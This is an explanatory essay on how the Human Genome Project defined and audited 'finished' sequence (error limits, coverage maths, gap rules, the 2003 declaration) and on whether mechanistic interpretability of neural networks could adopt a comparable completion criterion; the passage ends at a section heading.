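# Why genome sequencing had a well-defined completion criterion, and whether interpretability can have one

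## What a completion criterion is made of

Genome sequencing determines the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Both fields have at some point set out to describe a very large object in full. The consortium behind the Human Genome Project declared in April 2003 that it had finished (National Human Genome Research Institute, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project*, 2003). No interpretability team has been able to declare that it has fully described a large model. The team at the AI company Anthropic spent years on an agenda aimed at full understanding, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that its priorities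 have since moved towards work expected to benefit safety sooner.

The genome is enormous too, so size alone does not explain the contrast. The consortium had a completion criterion, a test agreed in advance for deciding when a description counts as finished. A description can pass such a test without covering everything. The 2003 sequence still lacked stretches that the machines of the time could not read reliably, but the consortium could call it finished because its definition of "finished" allowed those gaps.

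### Letters, reads and assembly

DNA can be written as a string of four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called bases. It has two strands, and the bases pair across them, A with T and C with G, so the sequence of one strand determines the other. Geneticists therefore measure DNA in base pairs but need to write only one letter for each pair. The DNA is divided into separate pieces called chromosomes. Humans have 22 numbered chromosomes plus the sex chromosomes X and Y, and most cells carry two sets, one from each parent. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) reports an assembly, built from a single cell line, in which one set with an X has 3,054,815,472 base pairs.

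No instrument reads a chromosome from end to end. Sequencing machines produce short stretches of sequence called reads. *Genome assembly in the telomere-to-telomere era* (Li and Durbin, 2023) gives a typical read length of a hundred to a few tens of thousands of letters, whereas most animal and plant chromosomes exceed ten million. So a laboratory breaks many copies of the DNA at random places and reads the fragments, and a computer then works out how they fit together, a step called assembly. If the last few hundred letters of one read match the first few hundred of another, the two probably come from overlapping places in the genome, and the program joins them. It joins as many reads as it can into continuous stretches called contigs. Where no read bridges the space between two contigs, there is a gap. Other evidence may still show the order and orientation of the contigs, and contigs arranged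 in this way, with the gaps between them, form a scaffold.

Because the breaks fall at random, some places end up in many reads and a few in none. Laboratories guard against this by sequencing the genome many times. Coverage is the average number of reads that include a given position in the genome. Ninety million reads of 1,000 letters, spread over three billion letters, give a coverage of thirty. High coverage also improves accuracy, since a misread letter in one read stands out against the other reads of the same position. Some projects first cut the genome into cloned fragments of tens to hundreds of thousands of letters, place those on a map, and assemble each one separately. Others assemble the reads from the whole genome together, which biologists call the shotgun method and which is cheaper but takes more computation.

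Repeated sequences make a genome hard to assemble. Suppose a sequence 6,000 letters long occurs at two places, once between neighbours A and B, and once between C and D. This is about the length of LINE1, an element that occurs many times in the human genome. With reads of 1,000 letters, every read from the middle of one copy could equally have come from the other. A program that follows the overlaps from A into the repeat can't tell whether B or D comes after it, so it may get the order wrong even if every letter is right. A read long enough to start in A and end in B resolves the ambiguity. Without one, a program can still sort the reads by copy if they are accurate enough to show the small differences that the copies have usually picked up by mutation. This is why Li and Durbin say that the ease of assembling a genome depends mainly on its repeats and not on its size.

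Repeats make up about 54 percent of the sequence that Nurk and colleagues assembled. Most are short and scattered, and modern reads span them. The repeats that are hard to sequence cluster in a few kinds of place. In the centromere, the constriction that divides a chromosome into two arms, a unit of about 170 letters recurs in arrays millions of letters long. Telomeres, the caps at the chromosome's ends, repeat the six letters TTAGGG. Five human chromosomes (13, 14, 15, 21 and 22) have short arms built largely of repeats, including rows of near-identical 45,000-letter units that carry the genes for part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Much of this material is heterochromatin, DNA that the cell keeps tightly packed and that holds few active genes. The looser remainder is euchromatin. BYU-Idaho's textbook *Chromosome Structure* places centromeres and telomeres in the heterochromatin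 and most genes in the euchromatin.

Geneticists also grade sequence by how much it has been repaired. Draft sequence has many gaps and uncertain letters, while finished sequence has been checked and repaired to an agreed standard. Neither grade covers what the letters do, which is recorded in the annotation, a list of the genes and other working elements with their positions along the string.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

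A trained neural network, stored as a file, is also a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs suit its developers' purposes, and after that they stay fixed. The biggest models have trillions of weights.

The basic working part is the neuron. It takes in several numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple fixed function f:

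activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron might have weights 0.5 and −1, no constant, and a function that turns negative totals into zero. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so the activation is 0. The activation depends on the input, while the weights are part of the network and stay the same for every input.

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on what the earlier ones have produced. In a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position, and each layer reads from that list and adds to it. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, while neurons work within a single position. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for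 Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron multiplies its activation by its own fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Anyone with the weights can run the network on any text and record every activation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* notes that the person at the computer can see the neurons, the connections and which neurons activate, but still has to work out what the network is doing. Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, compared this task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which contains every instruction the processor runs but not the names, comments and structure that made the program readable to its author.

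To recover some of that structure, researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern of activations that they take to represent one concept, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest case, each feature would have its own neuron, but more generally a feature is a direction in the space of activations. For example, suppose a layer of three neurons has activations (2, 0, 1), which form a point in three-dimensional space, and a feature is the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The feature's strength on this input is then 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Since a space has many more directions than axes, a network might store more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap. This hypothesis, called superposition, is why many researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

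A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces one behaviour. The usage goes back to a 2020 paper by Olah's team at OpenAI. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* summarises that paper's claim that features are the fundamental units and that weights link them into circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuit discovery more strictly, as the search for a minimal part of the computation responsible for a given behaviour. Suppose a model closes a bracket it opened twenty words earlier. Some component must register the open bracket, something must carry that information forward, and the score for the closing bracket must rise at the right moment. The circuit would be only those components and the weights between them.

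Researchers differ in how much of this they hope to do. Ambitious interpretability aims for a full mechanistic account, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. Pragmatic interpretability aims only for answers to particular useful questions, such as whether a model is concealing something. A pragmatic project can stop when it has its answer, so only ambitious interpretability needs a completion criterion for the whole network.

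### Five questions

A completion criterion has to specify five things: what the target is, what units to count it in, how much error to allow, who checks the result and how, and what each unit costs.

Geneticists had to choose what "the human genome" meant, because people differ from one another, each person carries two sets of chromosomes, and some repeat arrays vary in length even among the cells of one body. The reference they chose was a definite string, with two ends to every chromosome and a total length they could estimate beforehand. Without that length as a denominator, "99 percent done" would have had no meaning. A neural network's weights are already available, so the target has to be a description of what they do, which relates to the weights roughly as a genome's annotation relates to its sequence. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets the aim as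 a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as pseudocode. It is less clear what would count as such a specification, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Units make progress countable. In a genome, the unit is the base. All bases are the same kind of thing, two laboratories will count the same number in a given stretch, and a base read correctly stays correct whatever is found elsewhere. A neural network has several candidate units. Weights are easy to count, but a single weight means almost nothing alone. Neurons are also easy to count. Features may be closer to what a reader wants to know, but the length of a feature list depends on the method that produced it. Researchers still disagree about which unit to use. Cammarata, in *Neural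 Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the network's own neurons are the legible parts and that much of the field was wrong to look for others.

Permitted error has to cover both wrong entries and missing ones. Geneticists measure wrong letters with a quality score, Q = −10 log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that a given letter is wrong. Q30 means one error in 1,000 letters and Q40 one in 10,000. Even at Q40, a sequence of three billion letters contains about 300,000 mistakes, so a sequence can count as finished without being perfect. Missing letters need a separate rule about how many gaps may remain and of what kind. Neural networks have plenty of error measures, since one can always compute how far an explanation's output departs from the model's. It is harder to say how small that error should be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a team at Google DeepMind asks what a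 lower but non-zero error means for sparse autoencoders and what level would be enough. Nobody can yet convert such an error into an amount of understanding the way a quality score converts into expected mistakes per million letters.

Checking works best when it does not depend on trusting whoever did the work. Li and Durbin describe several tests that need only the assembly and a set of reads. One measures what fraction of the assembly's short strings of a fixed length never occur in the reads; a high fraction suggests wrong letters. Another aligns the reads to the assembly and measures coverage. A long stretch with twice the expected coverage suggests that the assembly program has merged two copies of a repeat into one. Another laboratory can also sequence the same DNA again.

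The nearest equivalent for a network is intervention. In ablation, a researcher removes a component or replaces its activation and sees what changes. If an explanation is right, ablating the parts it names should change the network's behavior, and ablating the rest should not. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reproduces the network's computation, not merely its final output. Interventions can give misleading results. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. Faithfulness alone is also too easy to achieve, because a full copy of the weights is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*,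 therefore score an explanation on both faithfulness and complexity. They argue that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations.

Cost per unit determines whether anyone will ever meet the criterion. For a genome, it is the money spent per base at a stated quality, and multiplying it by the genome's length gives a budget. The cost varies by region. A base in ordinary euchromatin is cheap to sequence, while one deep inside a centromere may be impossible to sequence at any price until better machines arrive. A standard that ignored this difference would leave a project stuck on its last few percent. For a network, the expenses are computing time and human attention, or increasingly the running time of AI agents that do the labelling. These expenses may fall very fast, but a cost per feature gives a total only if someone knows how many features there are.

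## The error and gap standard agreed in Bermuda in 1997

The centres that sequenced the human genome agreed how much error to allow, and how to check for it, at the second of two meetings in Bermuda, when they had finished less than 3 percent of the sequencing. At the first meeting, in February 1996, scientists and public funders from several countries agreed that large publicly funded centres should put their human sequence into the public domain quickly, in some cases daily, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*. Each centre was also to tell the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, which regions it meant to sequence.

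The second meeting, in February and March 1997, set the quality standard, which HUGO's *Summary of the Report of the Second International Strategy Meeting* (1997) records. The error rate should be one in 10,000 letters or less "for most sequence". Centres should verify each assembly with a restriction digest, which involves cutting the DNA with at least two enzymes and measuring the pieces. The long-term goal was no gaps, though the participants recognised that this was not yet routine. Whoever sequenced a region was responsible for closing its gaps.

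The centres needed a common standard partly because they were competing for regions of the genome. Under the 1997 rules, a centre could reserve a region for at most a year, and could reserve only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. Without a standard, a centre that stopped early on every piece would have moved on to new regions faster than a more careful one, and users of the public databases would have had no easy way to tell the two centres' work apart.

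The usual checks on scientific work did not help much either, according to *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999). Publicly funded laboratories were supposed to put new data into a public database within 24 hours, so no referee saw them first, and nobody was likely to sequence most of the genome a second time. Felsenfeld and colleagues trace the figure of one error in 10,000 letters to a workshop in the spring of 1996, and they mention one use for such accuracy. Common single-letter differences between people occur about once in 1,000 letters, so a sequence with more errors than that would be little help in finding them. At one error in 10,000, these differences outnumber the errors by about ten to one.

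### Adding up expected errors

A laboratory can't apply an error limit unless it can estimate its own error rate without knowing the right answer. In the 1990s, laboratories could do this with a program called Phred. Sequencing machines worked from many partial copies of a DNA strand, each ending at a different letter and carrying a dye that showed which letter that was. An electric field drew the copies through a gel, shortest first, past a laser that lit up the dyes. The machine recorded a trace, a row of coloured peaks with ideally one for each letter. Towards the end of a trace, the peaks spread, merged and became hard to tell from noise, which made base calling, or reading the letters from the peaks, unreliable. Ewing, Hillier and colleagues (1998), in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. I. Accuracy Assessment*, found that Phred made 40 to 50 percent fewer errors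 than the standard software on those machines.

Phred also estimated each letter's chance of being wrong. In *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, Ewing and Green (1998) describe calibrating these estimates on reads from 18 pieces of DNA that laboratories had already finished sequencing, so they knew which calls were mistakes. Around each peak they measured how evenly the peaks were spaced, the ratio of the largest unexplained peak to the smallest accepted one (in windows of seven and three peaks), and the distance to the nearest unresolved letter. From these measurements they built a table of 2,011 lines, each linking a combination of values to an error rate. To score a new letter, Phred took the same measurements and looked up the error rate in the table.

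They then tested the table on reads from 58 other pieces of DNA. Predicted and observed error rates agreed very well for scores below Q20. At higher scores, Phred slightly overestimated the error rate for one method of attaching the dyes and slightly underestimated it for the other.

Ewing and Green also wanted the scores to separate good base calls from bad ones. Suppose a million calls contain 10,000 errors. A program that gives every call a 1 percent chance of error is right on average, but it doesn't show a technician where errors are more likely. A more useful program would split the calls into one half-million with 9,000 errors and another with 1,000.

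A letter with quality score Q has a probability of error P = 10^(−Q/10). The expected number of errors in a stretch of sequence is the sum of P over all its letters, even if errors tend to cluster. *Consed* (Gordon, Abajian and Green, 1998) describes an editing program based on this sum. The laboratory sets a limit on expected errors, such as four in a piece of 40,000 letters. It then adds up the probabilities, counting each letter missing from a gap as one error, and works on the worst places until the total falls below the limit.

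Here is an invented example of such a piece:

| Letters | Quality | Chance of error per letter | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | Q50 | 0.00001 | 0.39 |
| 950 | Q30 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 50 | Q10 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| 40,000 | | | 6.34 |

The piece fails even though its average score is above Q49, because fifty bad letters account for most of the expected errors. If the laboratory resequences those fifty and raises them to Q30, their expected errors drop to 0.05 and the total drops to 1.39, so the piece passes. The laboratory can do this without knowing which letters are wrong.

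### A target of known length

Because every centre could estimate its error rate, the centres could count how much sequence they had finished. Felsenfeld and colleagues remark that very few sciences can measure their progress as easily. When they wrote, the public databases held 227.2 million letters of finished human sequence, up from 84.4 million in February 1998, and the total was growing by about 3 million a week. They included only gap-free stretches longer than 30,000 letters and counted overlapping stretches once.

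Since the genome has about 3 billion letters, anyone could calculate how much remained to be sequenced. At 3 million letters a week, the outstanding 2.8 billion would have taken about 18 years. At 10 million a week, a rate that Felsenfeld and colleagues expected the centres to pass within a couple of years, it would have taken a little over five. This calculation is possible because the target is a line of known length. Each finished stretch occupies a definite interval on that line, so laboratories can check whether their stretches overlap and subtract the finished part from the whole. Each gap inside a chromosome also has two known edges, and a laboratory can work inwards from either. *Assessing the Quality of Finished Genomic Sequence* (2003) puts the finished share at 25 percent in 2001 and 99 percent in 2003.

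### How far random reads go

The centres sequenced most of the genome one clone at a time, and each clone in two phases. A clone is a fragment of human DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. In the first phase the centres read random pieces of the clone, and in the second they aimed new reads at whatever the first had missed. Eric Lander and Michael Waterman had worked out in 1988 how much a given amount of random sampling should cover.

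Let G be the length of the target, L the length of a read and N the number of reads. The coverage is then

c = LN/G

Take any one letter of the target. A read covers it if the read starts at that letter or at one of the L − 1 letters before it. A read that lands at random therefore covers the letter with probability L/G and misses it with probability 1 − L/G. The chance that all N reads miss it is (1 − L/G)^N, which for a long target is very close to e^(−NL/G). So the uncovered fraction of the target is

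e^(−c)

The number of contigs depends on one more quantity, T, the number of letters by which two reads must overlap before the assembly program will join them. Each contig has exactly one read at its right-hand end, so it is enough to count those reads. A read is at the end of its contig if no other read starts within the next L − T letters, because any read that did would overlap it by at least T. On average N(L − T)/G reads start in a stretch of that length, which equals c(1 − T/L), and the chance that none does is e^(−c(1 − T/L)). Multiplying by the number of reads gives

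expected contigs = N e^(−c(1 − T/L))

Now take a clone of 150,000 letters, reads of 500 letters and a required overlap of 50. For a coverage of 8 the laboratory needs 8 × 150,000 / 500 = 2,400 reads. The uncovered fraction is e^(−8), or 0.000335, which comes to about 50 letters. The expected number of contigs is 2,400 × e^(−7.2), about 1.8. Other coverages give these results:

| Coverage | Reads | Uncovered letters | Expected contigs |
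|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 55,000 | 122 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 33 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 7 | 0.4 |

The last row gives 0.4 contigs, fewer than the minimum of one, because the derivation ignores the ends of the target, where the last read always ends a contig. At high coverage, the figure makes more sense as the expected number of breaks. Wendl and Waterston showed in *Generalized Gap Model for Bacterial Artificial Chromosome Clone Fingerprint Mapping* that the theory is consistent at high coverage, contrary to some earlier work.

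Some breaks occur where no sequence is missing. With T set to zero, the formula gives only 0.8 breaks at eightfold coverage. The other break comes from reads that overlap by fewer than 50 letters, which is too few for the program to join them.

Random sampling becomes inefficient at about this point. Increasing coverage from 8 to 10 takes 600 more reads and recovers about 43 letters, which a few reads started from the right places could also recover.

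The calculation also assumes that reads fall evenly on the target and that overlapping reads always come from adjacent places in it. Real DNA violates both assumptions. Repeats can make reads from different places appear to overlap, and the formula counts missed joins but not the false joins that result. False joins were common enough to matter. Mardis, McPherson and colleagues (2002), in *What is Finished, and Why Does it Matter*, report that in some projects, such as the sequencing of parts of rice chromosome 10, up to 30 percent of the first assemblies could conflict with other evidence.

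Reads were also unevenly distributed because laboratories grew the random pieces in bacteria before sequencing them. Bacteria delete or rearrange some sequences, and any stretch they cannot carry is missing from the reads. If 1 percent of the 150,000-letter clone could not be grown this way, 1,500 letters would stay missing at any coverage, compared with the 50 that the formula predicts at eightfold. In some regions the approach did not work at all. According to Mardis and colleagues, nobody was planning to sequence human centromeres when scientists first discussed the project, and by a strict definition no genome of a multicellular organism was yet completely finished. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) reports that even the polished human sequence had 341 gaps.

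### Finishing a clone

Geneticists call the second phase finishing. A trained technician, called a finisher, opens the assembled reads in a program such as Consed and looks for gaps, stretches with many expected errors, and places where a high-quality letter in one read disagrees with the other reads. Such a disagreement often means that the assembly program has stacked reads from two copies of a repeat on top of each other.

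The finisher then orders new reads for those places. For a weak stretch, the best choice is usually a read from the opposite strand or with a different dye chemistry, because a second read of the same kind tends to have errors in the same spots. For a gap, the laboratory makes a primer, a short piece of DNA that matches the known sequence near a contig's end, and starts a read there that extends into the gap. If that fails, the laboratory can copy the missing stretch directly with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), or break up a fragment that spans the gap and sequence the pieces.

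When the new reads come back, the assembly program assembles all the reads again. Gordon and colleagues thought that people are good at seeing that two reads should not overlap but much worse at being sure that they should. So in Consed, the finisher marks a false join and leaves the assembly program to find the right one. The laboratory repeats the cycle until the gaps are closed and the expected number of errors is under the limit.

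The last test, the restriction digest, checks whether the pieces are all present and in the right order, which quality scores do not measure. The laboratory cuts the clone with a restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and measures the fragments on a gel. A computer finds the same cutting sites in the assembled sequence and calculates how long the fragments should be. The Genomics Education Partnership's *Consed* teaches students this comparison as one of the main tests of an assembly. If the assembly has lost a repeat copy of 2,000 letters, the gel might show a fragment of 8,000 letters where the computer expects 6,000. An error that is hard to see with one enzyme may be obvious with another that cuts at different sites. Neither enzyme will reveal a very small deletion, or a single wrong letter unless it falls in a cutting site.

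Most of the decisions in this cycle are routine, and by the middle of 1998 some laboratories were leaving them to a program called Autofinish, which picks the new read expected to remove the most errors per dollar. *Automated Finishing with Autofinish* (2001) describes a test in which one experienced finisher worked on five clones twice, once choosing every read herself and once letting the program choose for the first three rounds. Choosing reads took her two to six times as long without the program.

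The same test gave an outside check on the laboratory's own quality scores. When the researchers compared the two versions of the four clones that she had completed, they found 67 errors, while the scores had predicted about 39. They attributed the difference partly to mistakes made while copying the DNA before sequencing, which produce a clear peak for the wrong letter. The overall error rates were still within the Bermuda limit, at 0.76 per 10,000 letters with the program and 0.35 without.

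### When to sign off

The Bermuda standard did not specify what a finisher should do when a gap would not close. The consortium adopted detailed rules on this at a later meeting, and they appear in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001). A finisher could sign off a clone without further comment if every region had reads from both strands, reads with a second chemistry, or a quality of Q30. The finisher also had to have tried to resolve every sequencing problem, covered each region with enough independent fragments, and confirmed the assembly with a digest.

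Stretches with weaker evidence, meaning reads from only one strand and one chemistry, could make up at most 5 percent of a clone and had to be at Q30 or better throughout. In a clone of 150,000 letters, 5 percent is 7,500 letters. At exactly Q30, the expected number of errors in them would be 7.5, half of the 15 that the Bermuda standard permits for the whole clone. Single-strand stretches that did not reach Q30 needed formal approval and could make up at most 1 percent.

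The rules set out what a centre had to try before leaving one of the hardest regions unresolved. If a tandem repeat (many copies of a unit in a row) would not resolve, the finisher had to anchor it to unique sequence on both sides, estimate its length by digest or PCR, and try to place every stray read. The finisher then had to join the two sides and attach the label "unresolved tandem repeat". The resulting entry looks continuous but may contain fewer copies of the repeat than the DNA does. In 2001 the centres had still not agreed on how to treat other gaps. Some filled them with the letter N, some joined the ends and added a note, and some thought that a clone with such a gap should not count as finished.

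So a clone could count as finished even with known gaps in its sequence. Whether it was finished therefore depended on the effort made as well as the result, and effort is harder for an outsider to check.

### The audits

The Bermuda meeting had also proposed that centres check one another's work. Felsenfeld and colleagues report that in the spring of 1997, nine groups funded by the National Human Genome Research Institute, the American agency in the project, exchanged raw data. Two other laboratories received the files for each chosen clone, reassembled them and compared the result with the published sequence. The two laboratories did not always agree, but in most cases they could tell good work from bad. In good work, the discrepancy rate was around one in 10,000.

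A second exercise, begun that September, added new sequencing to settle the discrepancies. The checkers examined 37 clones, totalling 1.7 million letters, from the 420 that the centres had called finished. One turned out to be the wrong clone. By the harsher of the two checkers' reports, 22 of the other 36 met the standard of one error in 10,000. Ten had between one and two errors per 10,000, one had between two and five, and three had more than five. Those three contained almost half of all the single-letter errors, and without them the rate was 120 errors in 1.59 million letters, about one in 13,000. More than half of the single-letter errors seemed to come from hand editing of the sequence, and the checkers could correct them from the original data.

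More than a third of a random sample of "finished" clones missed the limit on at least one checker's count, so the results were worse than the average suggests. They also partly reflected old work, because a clone was eligible however long ago the centre had completed it. The exercise could not detect gaps between neighbouring clones, and the checking took up a great deal of the centres' time. Felsenfeld and colleagues suggested giving the checking to a single specialised centre.

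The largest audit came at the end of the project. Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (2004), note that until then independent checks had covered fewer than 5 million of the more than 2.8 billion finished letters. At the institute's request, their group at Stanford examined a selection of the clones that seven centres had submitted between February 2001 and mid-2002. For each clone they made a fresh set of fragments, sequenced it to three or four times coverage, pooled the new reads with the original ones and finished the clone again to a high standard. They compared their version with the published one.

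In 197 clones, or 34.2 million letters, they found 636 wrong letters, one in about 54,000. Fifty-nine clones had no errors, and 184 had fewer than one per 10,000. The rate varied between centres from one in 25,000 to one in 154,000. Nearly every clone that failed did so because of a single large error. The group found 13 large errors, each of which affected at least 50 letters in a row or rearranged the sequence, and without them only one clone would have missed the limit. Most of the 13 were missing stretches of sequence, which arose when a fragment lost part of its DNA or when a centre joined two sides of a repeat on too little evidence.

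Schmutz and colleagues weighted each centre by its share of the genome and estimated nine wrong letters per million and about one large error per six million. Over 2.85 billion letters, that would be about 26,000 wrong letters, compared with the 285,000 the standard allowed, and about 475 large errors, for which the standard set no limit.

Those totals are rough. The group counted a mistake only if the centre's own data supported the right letter, which leaves out errors that arose while bacteria were copying the clone. They compared each sequence with its clone, not with the human genome the clone came from. They also sampled a limited period, and early work was probably worse. The centres they tested by resequencing had produced 55 percent of the genome. Another 39 percent came from Stanford with its partner institute and from the Sanger Institute in Britain, which checked each other by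 reassembling the existing data, a method that misses some errors. Nobody surveyed the last 6 percent. The tenfold margin on single-letter errors is large enough that I would still trust the claim that the sequence met its error limit. The evidence on large errors is much weaker because it rests on 13 cases.

The standard did not last. According to the Joint Genome Institute, an American sequencing centre, other genome projects soon adopted it and called anything short of it a draft, but newer machines later produced sequence of too many grades for the labels "finished" and "draft" to cover. The Sanger Institute's *Standards for a new genomic age* (2009) describes a replacement with six categories. The highest, still called "finished", required a sequence as complete as the methods of the time could reasonably make it, with fewer than one error in 100,000 letters, close to the rate that Schmutz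 and colleagues had estimated.

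## The Human Genome Project's declaration of completion in 2003

The Bermuda standard defined when a centre could declare a clone finished. To declare the whole genome finished, the consortium also had to decide which parts of the chromosomes counted, how much of those parts had to be sequenced, and what to do where every method failed. It made these decisions between 1998 and 2003, some in published plans and others as the work progressed.

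### The plan of 1998

In October 1998 the project's two American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, published goals for the next five years. The centres had by then finished 180 million letters, about 6 percent of the genome. The funders wanted the rest finished by the end of 2003, two years earlier than previously planned, a goal they called "audacious". They noted that 2003 would be the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of the double helix. By the end of 2001 the centres were to have finished a third of the genome and produced a "working draft" of most of the remainder, together covering at least 90 percent.

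After the project ended, its managers set out the main goals and results as follows:

| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part finished at 99.99% accuracy | 99% finished at 99.99% accuracy | April 2003 |
| Capacity and cost | 500 million letters a year at under $0.25 per finished letter | Over 1,400 million a year at under $0.09 | November 2002 |
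| Human variation | 100,000 mapped single-letter differences between people | 3.7 million | February 2003 |

The sequence goal in this table differs slightly from the one the funders wrote in 1998. Their plan gave no percentage for the finished sequence and called for the "complete human sequence" by the end of 2003. They kept the Bermuda error limit and the aim of a sequence without gaps, but they accepted that some gaps might be impossible to close and asked the centres to record the size and position of each one. The 95 percent figure and the restriction to the gene-containing part come from the project's later statements of its goals.

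The error limit was in place before the centres had done most of the sequencing, but the 95 percent coverage threshold seems to have been set later. A strict critic could say that the consortium chose part of its completion criterion while the work was under way. That criticism is less damaging because the centres went on to exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

### Chromosome 22 as a precedent

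In 1999 the consortium had to apply the idea of an irreducible gap for the first time. Dunham, Shimizu and colleagues published the first sequence of a human chromosome in *The DNA sequence of human chromosome 22* (1999) and called it "operationally complete". It had 33.4 million letters in 12 pieces, with 11 gaps between them and less than one error in 50,000 letters. They left out the chromosome's repetitive short arm, where nobody had found a protein-coding gene.

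Dunham and colleagues had no clone to sequence for ten of the gaps. They had used the sequence at the edges of each gap to search collections of clones that together held more than twenty copies of the genome, but found none that crossed it. If clones were distributed at random, twentyfold coverage would miss a given letter with a probability of about two in a billion (e^(−20)), so chance was not a plausible explanation. They concluded that bacteria could not carry these stretches. They did have a clone for the remaining gap, which was less than 2,000 letters long, but every sequencing method they tried on it failed.

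They could still estimate how much was missing. For most of the gaps, they stretched out DNA fibres, attached fluorescent markers to the sequence on either side, and measured the distance between the markers under a microscope. Including the estimated gaps, the long arm was 34.5 million letters long, and they had sequenced 97 percent of it. They wrote that closing the gaps would take considerable time and effort, and might be "a specialist activity outside the core genome-sequencing efforts".

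Some of the same scientists spent the following years on that specialist work. *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) reports that 8 of the 11 gaps had been closed, so the 1999 estimates can be checked. For the seven gaps nearest the chromosome's end, those estimates add up to between 600,000 and 650,000 letters. Cole and colleagues added 724,000 letters there, and fewer than 15,000 were still missing. The 1999 figures were somewhat low but good enough to support a claim of 97 percent.

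Some gaps were easier to reach than they had looked, because the collections already held clones extending into them that early searches had missed. The published sequence was also missing letters in four places where it appeared continuous, because the clone that the centres had sequenced lacked a piece of DNA. One of these clones carried a common human variant that lacks a working copy of the gene CYP2D6. Correcting all four places, none of which had been listed as a gap, added 126,000 letters, about 0.4 percent of the sequence.

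### Three announcements

On 26 June 2000 the consortium announced its working draft at the White House, jointly with Celera Genomics, a company that had assembled its own human genome. NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) reported that overlapping clones covered 97 percent of the genome. The centres had assembled sequence for about 85 percent of the genome and had finished 24 percent. The sequence averaged one error in 1,000 letters.

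The highest of these figures measured the map of clones, and readers could easily mistake it for the share of the genome that the centres had sequenced. That share was slightly below the draft's target of about 90 percent. At the London press conference, according to Walgate's *Public or private?*, a television reporter asked why the scientists had not waited until they had finished. The director of the Wellcome Trust, which paid for the British part of the project, answered that they had always promised a draft by 2000. At a White House (2000) press briefing that day, Francis Collins, the director of the National Human Genome Research Institute, also spoke of a promised milestone and said that the sequence was not "all finished and zipped up".

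Some of the figures in the June 2000 announcement of the draft genome were later lowered. *Tales of drafty genomes* (2014), a post on the genomics blog ACGT, points out that the early 2001 paper describing the draft gave its coverage as about 94 percent. The announcement had said that the average piece of DNA lay in an unbroken stretch of 200,000 letters, but in 2003 the consortium gave the draft's figure as 81,900. By then it also described the draft as covering 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, with about 150,000 gaps. The coverage figures differ partly because they use different denominators, and readers in June 2000 had no simple way to tell which one applied.

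The declaration of completion came on 14 April 2003. In its press release, NHGRI defined "finished sequence" as sequence that met the Bermuda error limit and whose only remaining gaps were regions that "cannot be reliably resolved with current technology". The sequence covered about 99 percent of the gene-containing regions and had fewer than 400 gaps. NHGRI said the project had finished more than two years ahead of schedule. That was true of the original deadline, the end of 2005, but the project was only about eight months ahead of the 1998 plan.

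The full scientific account followed in October 2004. The consortium reported a sequence of 2,851,330,913 letters, interrupted by 341 gaps, with about one error in 100,000 letters, and it called the sequence "near-complete". The three announcements compare as follows:

| | June 2000 | April 2003 | October 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Working draft | Finished | Near-complete |
| Sequence covered | About 85% of the genome | About 99% of the gene-containing part | 2.85 billion letters, about 99% of the euchromatin |
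| Gaps | About 150,000 | Fewer than 400 | 341 |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

The 2003 release gave the maximum error rate allowed, and the 2004 paper gave a measured rate, so the tenfold difference between them does not reflect a real improvement of that size. *Human genome project completed* (Genome Biology, 2003) reports that Robert Waterston, who led one of the largest centres, had already quoted one error in 100,000 at the April 2003 press conference.

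### What happened to "no gaps"

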